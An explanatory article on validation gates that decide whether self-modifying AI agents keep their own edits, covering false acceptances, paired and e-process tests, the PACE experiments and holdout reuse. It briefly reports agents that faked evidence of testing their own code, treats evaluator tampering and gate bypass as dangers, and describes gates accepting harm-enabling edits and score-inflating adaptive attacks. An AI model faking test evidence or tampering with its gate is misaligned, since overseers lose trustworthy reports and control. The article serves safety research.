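# Validation gates on self-modifying AI agents: what requiring a measured held-out gain guarantees, and what it does not

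## Self-modifying agents and the decision to keep a change

A self-modifying AI agent is a language-model system that can change parts of itself: the instructions it reads before each task, the tools it calls, the code that runs it, or the model's weights. Engineers call the software around the model its harness. Some proposed changes help, many do nothing, and some that sound sensible make the agent worse, so the system needs a rule for which changes to keep. The most common rule is a *validation gate*, under which the system adopts a changed version of the agent only if it beats the current one, by a stated standard, on tasks the developers set aside for this test.

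Developers introduced such gates to stop bad edits from accumulating. Many now also describe them as safety measures, but a gate can stop bad edits from accumulating without making the agent safe.

### One round of the loop

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own instructions. The study gave the model MiniMax M2.5 a bare harness and ran it on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that a checking program marks as passed or failed. The agent's opening instruction was to inspect the workspace and find the smallest part worth editing. With this instruction, the agent sometimes explored at length and stopped without writing the file the task required.

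In each round, the version now in use, the *incumbent*, attempts a set of tasks. An evaluation program groups the failures by what the checker rejected and what the agent did to cause the rejection. The same model, running under the same harness, then acts as the *proposer*. It reads the summary of failures and writes several edits, each aimed at one group. Applying an edit to the incumbent produces a *candidate*. One candidate in the MiniMax run extended the opening instruction, telling the agent to identify the output that the task requires, create a first version as early as possible, and then improve it. Another turned on an existing setting that interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages and tells it to stop repeating itself.

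The gate then tests the incumbent and each candidate on the original tasks and on a second group that the proposer never sees. It accepts a candidate that passes more tasks than the incumbent in at least one group and no fewer in the other. It therefore rejects a candidate that gains ten passes in one group but loses one in the other, even though its total rose. If the gate accepts no candidate, the incumbent stays. If it accepts several in the same round, the system merges them, and the merged version becomes the incumbent before it is first scored at the start of the next round.

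MiniMax's pass rate rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the visible tasks and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the hidden ones. The percentages imply 21 hidden tasks with two attempts at each, so hidden passes rose from 17 to 26 out of 42 attempts. Zhang and colleagues tried three models on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations improved on both visible and hidden tasks. The smallest gain on hidden tasks was 1.5 percentage points, or one extra pass in 66 attempts, for the model GLM-5 on a set of software repairs.

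### What the gate estimates

One extra pass in 66 is a fact about those 66 attempts. The quantity of interest is the *true score*, the expected score over the whole distribution of tasks, and nobody can observe it directly. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, write it as follows. Let r(s, z), a number between 0 and 1, be the score of version s on task z, and let P be the distribution from which tasks come. Then

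U(s) = E[r(s, Z)], with Z drawn from P,

and for an incumbent s and a candidate c the difference that matters is μ = U(c) − U(s).

The *validation set* is the finite sample of tasks from which the gate estimates μ. It has to be separate from the tasks that went into building the candidate, because a proposer can write the answers to tasks it has seen straight into the instructions. With n validation tasks the estimate is the average of r(c, z) − r(s, z) over them. A *greedy gate*, the simplest kind, accepts whenever that average is above zero. A stricter gate requires a *margin*: the average must exceed some positive amount fixed in advance. (Some papers, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) among them, use "margin" for the difference observed, which is another quantity.)

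A *false acceptance* is the adoption of a candidate whose true score is no better than the incumbent's, so that μ ≤ 0. This includes useless changes as well as harmful ones, because useless changes can also cause problems as they accumulate. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes instruction files that grow round after round as optimizers append one-off fixes, until the rules contradict one another. The opposite error is rejecting a candidate that was better. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a low false-acceptance rate means little unless we also know how many good changes the gate accepts.

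An *audit set* consists of tasks that no decision ever uses, kept only to check afterwards whether the decisions were right. *Self-Harness* has none, because the hidden tasks on which MiniMax reached 61.9% are the same tasks that the gate used to choose among candidates. An audit set stops being one once a decision uses it, which is easy to miss. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent saw its completed tasks rise in its own tests, though never by more than two standard errors. It asked for a check on reserved tasks, and when the check did not confirm the gain, the agent withdrew the edit. Because that result decided whether to keep the edit, the reserved tasks were serving as a validation set, and only further untouched tasks could have audited the outcome.

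### What may change, and what must not

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts modifications by depth. The shallowest change assets, the survey's term for stored memories, written procedures, tools and the context the model receives. Deeper ones alter the architecture, meaning the harness code, the workflow and the division of labour among several agents. The deepest alter the model's weights. Deeper changes each affect more of the agent's decisions and are harder to trace or undo. Commercial products mostly limit changes to assets and editable harnesses, where an engineer can read them.

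The loop has the same form at every depth, but a passing score is easy to misread when the agent changes its weights. Suppose an agent proposes a lower learning rate, trains a new copy of the model with it, and the copy scores higher than the current model. As Wu and colleagues note, this is evidence for adopting that copy, but not for making the lower learning rate a standing policy, since another training run with the same setting could produce a worse model. Approving the policy would require scores from repeated new training runs.

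The agent must not be able to alter or bypass the gate, its data or its records, a condition called *gate integrity*. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) include this condition in their definition of the field, under which a candidate may revise the checks that the agent runs on its own work but not the final assessment. Wu and colleagues likewise place the evaluator, access to the test data and the accounting of past decisions in a protected layer, and their guarantees assume that this layer works as specified.

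### From proof to benchmark score

The original proposal, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. The searcher generates replacement programs, each paired with an attempted proof, until it proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that switching to the replacement now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

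If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching for rewrites. The value of leaving it unchanged therefore includes any better replacement the machine might find later. From this, Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem: if the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a rewrite when it would have done better to wait. A rewrite may even replace the proof searcher, because the proof already accounts for the consequences.

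The Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak (by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some truths can't be proved from them) or because time runs out. For agents built on language models, this rules out nearly every change of interest. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which should help a coding agent. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that the tool will help, so one has to try it.

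The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change by running the modified agent on a coding benchmark. It starts from one coding agent, a fixed language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a child. The child is then tested in stages. On SWE-bench, which consists of real issues from software repositories, every child gets 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code get 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to 200.

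After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two comparison runs did worse, one that kept the modifying agent fixed and one that kept no archive and always built on the latest version. The scores depend on the models of the time, and the lasting contribution is the method. The Polyglot result also bears directly on gates, because the gain was smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50-task sample that guided the search. Scores on the sample had risen 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but when Zhang, Hu and colleagues re-scored the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points.

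By the definition above, the Darwin Gödel Machine has no validation gate. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, and its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted this leniency because their best SWE-bench agent descends from two versions that scored below their own parents and that a strict gate would have rejected. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, rating an agent by the results of all its descendants.

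Many systems of 2026 have nonetheless returned to keeping a single current version and replacing it only when a change passes an explicit gate. They differ mainly in how much evidence they require. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) accepts any strict improvement. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) applies a similar test to harness edits while also training the model's weights. The loop in *Veritas* (2026), which improves a system for writing checking programs, began with a lenient rule and later required statistical significance and a confirmation run. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keep a small archive and predict which edits are worth testing before running them. Across twelve runs with GPT-4o, the selected agents averaged 87.0% on programming problems not used in the search, compared with 81.2% for the starting agent.

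| System | What may change | What it takes to be kept | Audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues (Darwin Gödel Machine) | The agent's own Python code | Compiles and can still edit code | None during the search; full Polyglot and transfer tests afterwards |
| *Self-Harness* | Declared parts of the harness | Passes fall on neither task group and rise on one | None |
| Yang and colleagues (SkillOpt) | One instruction document | Strictly higher validation score | Separate test tasks |
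| *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* | Harness components, alongside weights | Higher validation score | Untouched test set |
| *Veritas* | Listed instruction files and run parameters | In later rounds, p below 0.05 over two runs, and a gain in the confirmation run | Separate test tasks |
| Darzi and colleagues | The agent's scaffold code | A place in an archive of four; the top validation score wins at the end | 100 or 145 problems, depending on the benchmark |

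All of these rules are much weaker than the theorem they replaced. Schmidhuber's proof compared the agent's whole future with and without the change, and covered everything in the utility function. A benchmark comparison measures only how two versions perform today on a sample of tasks, and only the abilities those tasks test.

### Three claims that people run together

The gate's reputation as a safety mechanism is easy to understand. It is often the only point in the loop where anything besides the proposer's own reasoning affects which changes are adopted. It leaves the agent unchanged by default and doesn't require a human to read every edit. Yang and colleagues call SkillOpt's gate a "safety check". Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call their combination of a validation margin and a limit on the agent's complexity a "guardrail", and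 conclude with what "safe self-improvement" requires. Shah and Kathrotia include a gate in their formal statement of the problem and treat tampering with the evaluator as one of the dangers to prevent.

Yang and colleagues report that gating keeps harmful proposals from accumulating, but "harmful" here means that a proposal lowers the score. Three different claims are involved, and each needs its own evidence.

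The rule accepts only changes that raise the validation score, but this does not guarantee a higher true score, because the validation score is an estimate from a sample. The shrinking Polyglot gain shows how far the two scores can diverge after a long search. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run stays within a chosen level if each test is valid given everything that came before it and the tests' error allowances add up to no more than that level. A real loop may not meet these conditions.

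**An accepted change can still harm performance elsewhere**, because an average can rise while particular abilities decline. Under the *Self-Harness* rule, a candidate that newly solves three hidden tasks and newly fails two others is accepted, because the rule counts how many tasks pass, not which ones. Wei and colleagues make the general point that a gain on a mixture of tasks does not ensure that performance is retained within each group. In a mild case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version evolved only on Python exercises did slightly better on Python, and worse on other languages, than the version evolved on all of the languages. It still beat the starting agent on both, so the loss was relative, but a gate that tested only Python would not have detected it.

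A held-out gain does not show that a change is safe unless the score measures safety, and a pass rate on coding tasks does not. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt's loop on harmful tasks, with the judge set to reward completion of the harmful objective. An edit that made the agent better at causing harm could then pass the gate and become part of its permanent instructions. This setup was deliberate, so it is not evidence that an ordinary benchmark would select for malice, but it does show that the gate can accept harmful edits if the score rewards them. A more ordinary risk is an edit whose danger the score does not measure. For example, an instruction to delete old files without asking first might raise the pass rate and break nothing in the benchmark, and more validation data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

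The builders of these systems tend to be more careful on this point than you would expect from the vocabulary. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, whose agents faked evidence of testing their own code in some runs, ran everything in isolated environments and describe benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient". *Self-Harness* says that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates than requiring that the pass rate not fall.

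## When a measured gain is evidence of a real gain

Suppose the incumbent and a candidate each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, so the candidate is no better. The gate tests each on 40 tasks, and the results are independent. Each agent passes 24 tasks on average, but 21 or 27 would be unremarkable. The difference between their pass counts has a standard deviation of about 4.4 tasks (the square root of 2 × 40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 11 percentage points. The counts tie about 9% of the time, and otherwise each agent is equally likely to be ahead. The candidate therefore scores higher, and the greedy gate accepts it, in about 45% of comparisons.

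When such a candidate wins, it leads by nearly four tasks on average, so the system's log records a gain of almost 10 points although the true gain is zero. The problem gets worse if the proposer writes four such candidates and the gate compares only the best scorer with the incumbent, because the best scorer wins about three times in four.

Passing this gate is therefore weak evidence of a real gain. A candidate with a true score of 70%, ten points above the incumbent, would pass about 80% of the time, which is less than twice as often as a candidate that only equals the incumbent. If one candidate in ten were ten points better and the rest equalled the incumbent, about five in six acceptances would be false.

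Real proposers can have hit rates about that low. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every proposal on 600 separate tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the version they would have replaced, depending on the model and the task. The accepted gains were also inflated, as in the worked case. For changes accepted in the first round, before the loop had reused any validation task, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 validation tasks, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

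More validation tasks make the reported gain more accurate, but they don't stop the greedy gate from accepting useless changes. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes with probability (1 − the chance of a tie)/2, which rises toward one half as more tasks make ties rarer. With 1,000 tasks, it passes 49% of the time. More tasks do help reject worse candidates. One five points below the incumbent passes about 29% of the time with 40 tasks and 7% with 400.

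*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested this by giving a greedy gate edits that changed nothing. With batches of 40 tasks, the gate accepted 36% of these edits. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes ties more common than in the worked case. *HarnessBank* (2026) screens out some of these edits before testing for a gain. It requires each edit to emit a signal when it runs, and treats an edit that never does as inert.

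Some of the noise comes from which tasks happen to be in the set, and some from the agent, which may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, removes only part of the agent's noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so the verdict changed on 7.5% of the problems. Most of these changes came from batching, in which a server processes several requests together and the arithmetic differs slightly with the mix. In a direct test of this, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

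### Keeping the incumbent's old score

The 45% figure assumes that the gate remeasures the incumbent for each comparison. A loop can save money by reusing the incumbent's earlier score and testing only the candidate. The chance of a false acceptance then depends on how much luck raised or lowered that score.

| Stored score of an incumbent whose true score is 60% | Chance that an equal candidate beats it | Chance that a candidate with a true score of 70% beats it |
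|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 24 of 40 | 44% | 88% |
| 28 of 40 | 7% | 44% |

High stored scores are more likely, because a greedy gate selects incumbents for scoring well. A stored 28 protects against useless changes, but it also rejects a real ten-point improvement more than half the time. Hu and Tang use the term *lock-in* for this possible effect, in which the incumbent's good luck adds an unintended margin to the gate. It can also arise when the gate remeasures the incumbent on the same tasks, since an agent that happened to suit those tasks will probably suit them again. Their runs show patterns consistent with lock-in, though they did not isolate it as the cause.

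### Scoring both agents on the same tasks

The gate can remove much of the noise by giving both agents the same tasks. Each task then has one of four outcomes. If both agents pass or both fail, the task says nothing about which is better, and the gate ignores it. If only the candidate passes, count a win; if only the incumbent passes, count a loss. Write b for the long-run share of tasks that are wins and c for the share that are losses. The true difference μ is b − c, and the variance of its estimate from n tasks is

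[(b + c) − (b − c)²] / n.

When two equally good agents take the same 40 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores depends only on how often they disagree. It is 7.1 points if they disagree on 20% of tasks and 5 points if they disagree on 10%, compared with 11 points when they take separate tests. A candidate that differs from the incumbent by one edited paragraph will often give the same result on most tasks, so using the same tasks for both has no downside and can reduce the noise a lot. *HarnessBank* compares each candidate with its parent on identical tasks for this reason.

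Even with pairing, the greedy rule often accepts a candidate that is no better. With 20% disagreement and no true difference, the candidate still has more wins than losses about 43% of the time. Pairing makes the errors smaller, but they favour the candidate as often as before. The gate therefore also needs a threshold for how far wins must outnumber losses.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each disagreement. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate did. In ten disagreements, a fair coin would win nine or more 1.1% of the time and eight or more 5.5% of the time, so a gate working at the 5% level accepts a candidate with nine wins but rejects one with eight.

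This calculation is valid only if the tester decides in advance how many tasks to run. Suppose a tester checks the result after 5, 8 and 11 disagreements and accepts the candidate the first time the result is below 5%. The candidate then passes with five wins out of five, seven out of eight, or nine out of eleven. A fair coin would meet each of these thresholds less than 4% of the time, but it would meet at least one of them 6.3% of the time, and more checks would raise that figure. Stopping early is still attractive, because every task requires two agent runs and many candidates are obviously good or bad after a few tasks.

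### Betting on the disagreements

An e-process lets the tester look after every task. Think of a gambler who doubts that the candidate is no better and bets money against that claim:

1. The gambler starts with wealth E = 1.
2. Both agents attempt the next task. If they tie, nothing happens.
3. If they disagree, the gambler has staked a fraction λ of current wealth on a win for the candidate. With w = 1 for a win and w = 0 for a loss, wealth becomes E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)).
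4. If E has reached 1/α, the gate accepts the candidate and stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next task, and if the tasks run out, it rejects.

Here α is the false-acceptance probability that the designer will tolerate. With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. With α = 0.05, the gambler must turn 1 into 20. This run has eleven wins and two losses:

| Disagreement | Result | Wealth |
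|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 1.50 |
| 2 | Win | 2.25 |
| 3 | Loss | 1.13 |
| 4 | Win | 1.69 |
| 5 | Win | 2.53 |
| 6 | Win | 3.80 |
| 7 | Loss | 1.90 |
| 8 | Win | 2.85 |
| 9 | Win | 4.27 |
| 10 | Win | 6.41 |
| 11 | Win | 9.61 |
| 12 | Win | 14.42 |
| 13 | Win | 21.62: accept |

Why is 20 the right threshold? If the candidate is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable. A fair one has an average multiplier of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so no way of deciding when to stop can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. Now imagine many such gamblers, each of whom stops on reaching 20. If a fraction p of them get there, they alone contribute at least 20p to the average, and the average is at most 1, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality:

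P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts Jean Ville's result about a gambler who starts with one unit and tries to win the casino's entire capital. Ville's inequality allows people to check the results early because it covers the whole path of the gambler's wealth rather than its value at one chosen moment. Likewise, *Betting on Bets* (2026) gives the general definition of an e-process as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, at any stopping time, is at most 1 if the claim under test is true.

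Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence than a test with a fixed sample size. In the run above, a McNemar test planned for exactly 13 disagreements would have accepted ten wins and three losses, but the e-process reaches only 7.2 on those results, too low to accept. It accepts after eight wins with no losses, ten wins with one loss, or eleven wins with two. When there are few tasks, the e-process is therefore much stricter than its nominal 5%. If only eight disagreements turn up, the candidate has to win them all, which an equally good candidate would do once in 256 attempts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a lower threshold for testers who commit to a maximum number of observations. They can still stop sooner, but they may lose the guarantee if they continue past the maximum.

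### The PACE experiments

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) used this test in a self-editing loop. The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, solving grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the agent's system prompt, the only part that could change. The gate used the same 40 validation tasks every round, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. Another 120 audit tasks were used only to label changes after the gate had accepted them. A change was "false" if accuracy on the audit tasks did not rise, and "harmful" if it fell.

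In the controlled experiment, Shawn planted a bad instruction in the prompt, so that the proposal to delete it would bring a large, known gain. The stochastic experiment had no such gain to find, and the agent ran at temperature 0.7, which makes its answers vary between attempts. The first experiment used five random seeds and the second only three.

| Experiment and model | Greedy: changes accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: accuracy change, in points | PACE: changes accepted per run | PACE: share false | PACE: accuracy change, in points |
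|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Controlled, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| Stochastic, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Stochastic, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| Stochastic, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

In the controlled runs, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. At 1.5B, the greedy gate also accepted it and reached the same accuracy, but it accepted a few useless or harmful edits as well. At 3B, the greedy gate's average was 20 points lower than PACE's, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE) that five runs are too few to establish a difference. Shawn therefore claims that PACE is more reliable, not that its average is higher. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped each comparison as soon as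 it had enough evidence.

The contrast is larger in the stochastic runs. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when there was no large improvement to find. Most of these changes did little damage. On the 3B model, none of them raised audited accuracy, but accuracy ended where it started, so nearly all of them must have had no effect on it. The clearest loss was 4.9 points, on the smallest model. The 1.5B model lost 3.1 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 7 points.

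PACE's own 33% in those rows means little, because it is based on a single accepted change at each of the two sizes (an average of 0.3 over three runs). A single change cannot be one-third false, so the figure is presumably an average over the runs, in which case the change accepted at each size was false.

A conventional paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in the controlled runs and, like PACE, accepted fewer than one change per run in the stochastic runs. The experiments therefore support paired testing in general more than they support the e-process, which is distinctive in allowing early stopping. Shawn repeated parts of both experiments on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions, with three seeds each, and found the same pattern. On ordinary GSM8K, with no planted instruction and little left to gain from prompt edits, both gates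 accepted almost no changes.

### What PACE misses and what it leaves open

When Shawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE kept an average gain of 14. The greedy gate kept the full 18 but had a 17% share of false acceptances, all of them harmful. PACE lost part of the gain because it requires at least eight more wins than losses, which is 20 points on a set of 40 tasks, and an 18-point gain produces an average lead of only 7.2. The 57-point gain in the main experiment produces a lead of about 23, so it passes easily, and it still passed when Shawn cut the validation set to 20 tasks or tightened α to 0.01. Those checks show little about the modest gains that most edits offer. In *Self-Harness*, for example, MiniMax's whole improvement on hidden tasks is a lead of only nine.

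Ordinary paired tests have the same difficulty in a milder form. With 40-task batches, So and colleagues found that a paired test at the 5% level accepted a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, while the greedy gate accepted it in 96%. A gain of that size is a lead of three tasks, but the test requires at least five wins.

Shawn recommends a larger validation budget, or a higher α, where missed gains matter more than false ones. With the stake fixed at one half, a larger budget helps only up to a point, because wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% of them is truly better, but the stake is too large for that win rate, and PACE would accept the candidate a little under half the time even with unlimited tasks. With a stake of 0.2, PACE would eventually accept it, typically after about 150 disagreements.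 The guarantee still holds if the stake changes between disagreements, provided the gate sets each stake before seeing the result. Hu and Tang used such a rule in some of their exploratory runs.

The audit labels are estimates too. On 120 tasks, an edit that truly adds one percentage point and changes the outcome on a tenth of the tasks would appear useless or harmful about four times in ten. In the stochastic experiment, the audit ran the agent at temperature zero while the loop ran it at 0.7, so the audit could label an edit false even if it made the agent steadier at 0.7. These errors are too small to explain the 13 to 21 acceptances per run, but they make the exact percentages uncertain.

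The evidence comes only from prompt edits, tested on one family of small models in a loop that Shawn, an independent researcher, built for the purpose. Shawn argues that the gate would also work for edits to code or tools, because it needs only paired results, but has not tested this. The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. It does not cover how errors add up over a long run, and it assumes that past decisions on the same 40 tasks have not shaped the candidate. Hu and Tang point out that it also fails if the system picks the best scorer among several candidates and then tests only that one on the same results.

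Hu and Tang provide an outside check. They found some harm from greedy acceptance in exploratory runs with three seeds. The harm did not recur in a pre-registered study with eight seeds, where greedy loops on the corresponding task ended 0.6 points below their start, within the margin of error. They also replayed single decisions from earlier runs, drawing a new sample of tasks for each. Every rule took the highest-scoring of up to four candidates and then decided whether to accept it, so PACE's formal guarantee did not apply. The table gives the average change in true accuracy per decision, in points.

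| Rule | 16 tasks | 32 tasks | 64 tasks | 128 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | +0.06 | +0.20 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Always choosing the truly best candidate | +1.40 | +1.42 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

With 16 tasks, PACE avoided the greedy gate's losses mainly by accepting almost nothing, because a set that small rarely produces a lead of eight. With 64 tasks, the two performed equally well. With 128, all three rules gained about half a point per decision, less than a third of the available gain.

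## Which data still count as held out

Hu and Tang drew new tasks for each decision they replayed. A real loop usually tests every candidate on the same validation tasks. This weakens the evidence even if the agent never sees the tasks, because the results of each round shape later candidates. An accepted edit becomes part of the incumbent, so the next candidate builds on whatever happened to suit those tasks. If the loop reports scores, the proposer also learns from rejected edits.

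Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it changes how fast errors can grow. Suppose someone fixes k candidates before looking at the n validation tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each candidate and added up, the chance that any of the k validation scores misses its true score by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 held-out tasks and 95% confidence, a single candidate's measured score is within 4.3 points of its true score, and the scores of 100 candidates chosen in advance are all within 6.4 points. Testing many such candidates therefore adds little error. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that these bounds no longer apply once the choice of a candidate depends on earlier scores. The error can then grow with the square root of the number of candidates tested, instead of the square root of that number's logarithm.

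### Random edits that raise the score

Suppose a validation set has 100 yes/no questions whose correct answers come from coin flips, so every agent has a true score of 50%. The questions are sorted into 20 groups of five by something irrelevant, such as ID number. The agent starts with arbitrary answers. Each edit reverses the agent's answers to one group, and a greedy gate keeps the edit if the validation score rises.

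Reversing the answers in a group of five raises the score if the agent had at most two right, which happens half the time. After 20 edits, about ten of them accepted, every group has at least three right answers, and the average is 3.44. The validation score has risen from 50% to about 69%, but the agent still scores 50% on new questions. The proposer produced this increase without seeing any questions, using only 20 verdicts of "accept" or "reject".

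A greedy gate accepts noise, and a stricter gate can too if the proposer sees each candidate's score. Suppose the gate uses a paired test at the 1% level. No single reversal can pass, because a fair coin wins five out of five 3% of the time. But the proposer can combine the reversals that raised the score into one candidate, which typically wins 34 of its 50 disagreements with the incumbent. A fair coin would do as well less than 1% of the time, so the useless candidate passes. The test assumes that the candidate is independent of chance results on these tasks, but the proposer used those results to build it.

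Blum and Hardt describe an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote on each answer. This improves the leaderboard score by on the order of √(k/n), where n is the number of answers the leaderboard uses for scoring. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 answers, and the majority vote did no better than guessing on 8,000 others.

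Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to the label. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

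### Four remedies and what they cost

**Using fresh tasks for every decision** fully restores the ordinary guarantees. At 40 tasks per decision, 100 decisions use 4,000 tasks instead of 40. Shawn objects that an agent rarely has such a supply of new labelled tasks. The proposer can study the tasks after the gate has used them, which reduces the waste, but someone still has to write and grade them.

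**A separate selection set** is less demanding. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent from Meta that enters machine-learning competitions. They split the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and 10% for choosing the final one. The agent sees its scores on the second part but never the labels, and the third part is used only after the search ends. The drawback is that a fifth of the labelled data is unavailable for training.

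The candidates are fixed before the selection set is used, so the logarithmic bound applies. If a gate used the selection set every round, later candidates would build on ones accepted using that set, and it would become a second validation set. The method therefore protects only the final choice, not the decisions along the way, so it does not help an agent that keeps modifying itself while in service and never makes a final choice.

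**The reusable holdout** of Dwork and colleagues allows repeated questions but limits what each answer reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows when the proposer's visible tasks serve as the training set and the validation tasks as the holdout:

1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B.
2. For each candidate, compute its average score on the visible tasks and on the validation tasks.
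3. If the two differ by less than T plus random noise, return the visible-task score. The proposer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise, return the validation score with random noise added, and reduce B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single validation task on the answers, a property known as differential privacy, so a proposer can't piece together what suits those tasks. The guarantee allows m candidates, each chosen in any way from the earlier answers. Set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)), where τ is the error one will tolerate and β the chance of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score, as long as fewer than B candidates have had visible-task scores more than τ/2 away from their true scores. The number of validation tasks needed is of order

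(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

For 100 candidates, a budget of 10, a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence, the explicit formulas behind the theorem require about 14 million validation tasks, because "of order" hides very large constants. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. In their experiment, they chose lower values than the proof requires and drew the noise from a different distribution. With those settings, 10,000 held-out examples were enough to prevent the false 63%, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were informative. The practical case for Thresholdout therefore rests more on simulations than on the theorem. An agent that overfits its visible tasks would also use up the budget quickly.

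**The Ladder** releases a score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. Blum and Hardt state it in terms of error, and in terms of scores it reads:

1. Choose a step η. Start with no released score.
2. Score each new candidate on the validation set.
3. If it beats the last released score by more than η, release the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, repeat the last released score.

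A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times. That leaves relatively few possible histories of releases, and so few candidates that a proposer could ever reach by reacting to them. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of those candidates at once. After t candidates, the released score is within ε + η of the best true score submitted so far, except with probability at most

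exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

With the best choice of step, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the proposer uses the answers. For 100 candidates, with η and ε both at five points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 40,000 tasks, which is far fewer than Thresholdout needs but still a thousand times as many as PACE used. The drawback is that the proposer gets no feedback on improvements smaller than the step. The guarantee also covers only the best score to date. It does not ensure that each released improvement is real, because the allowed error of ε + η is larger than the step.

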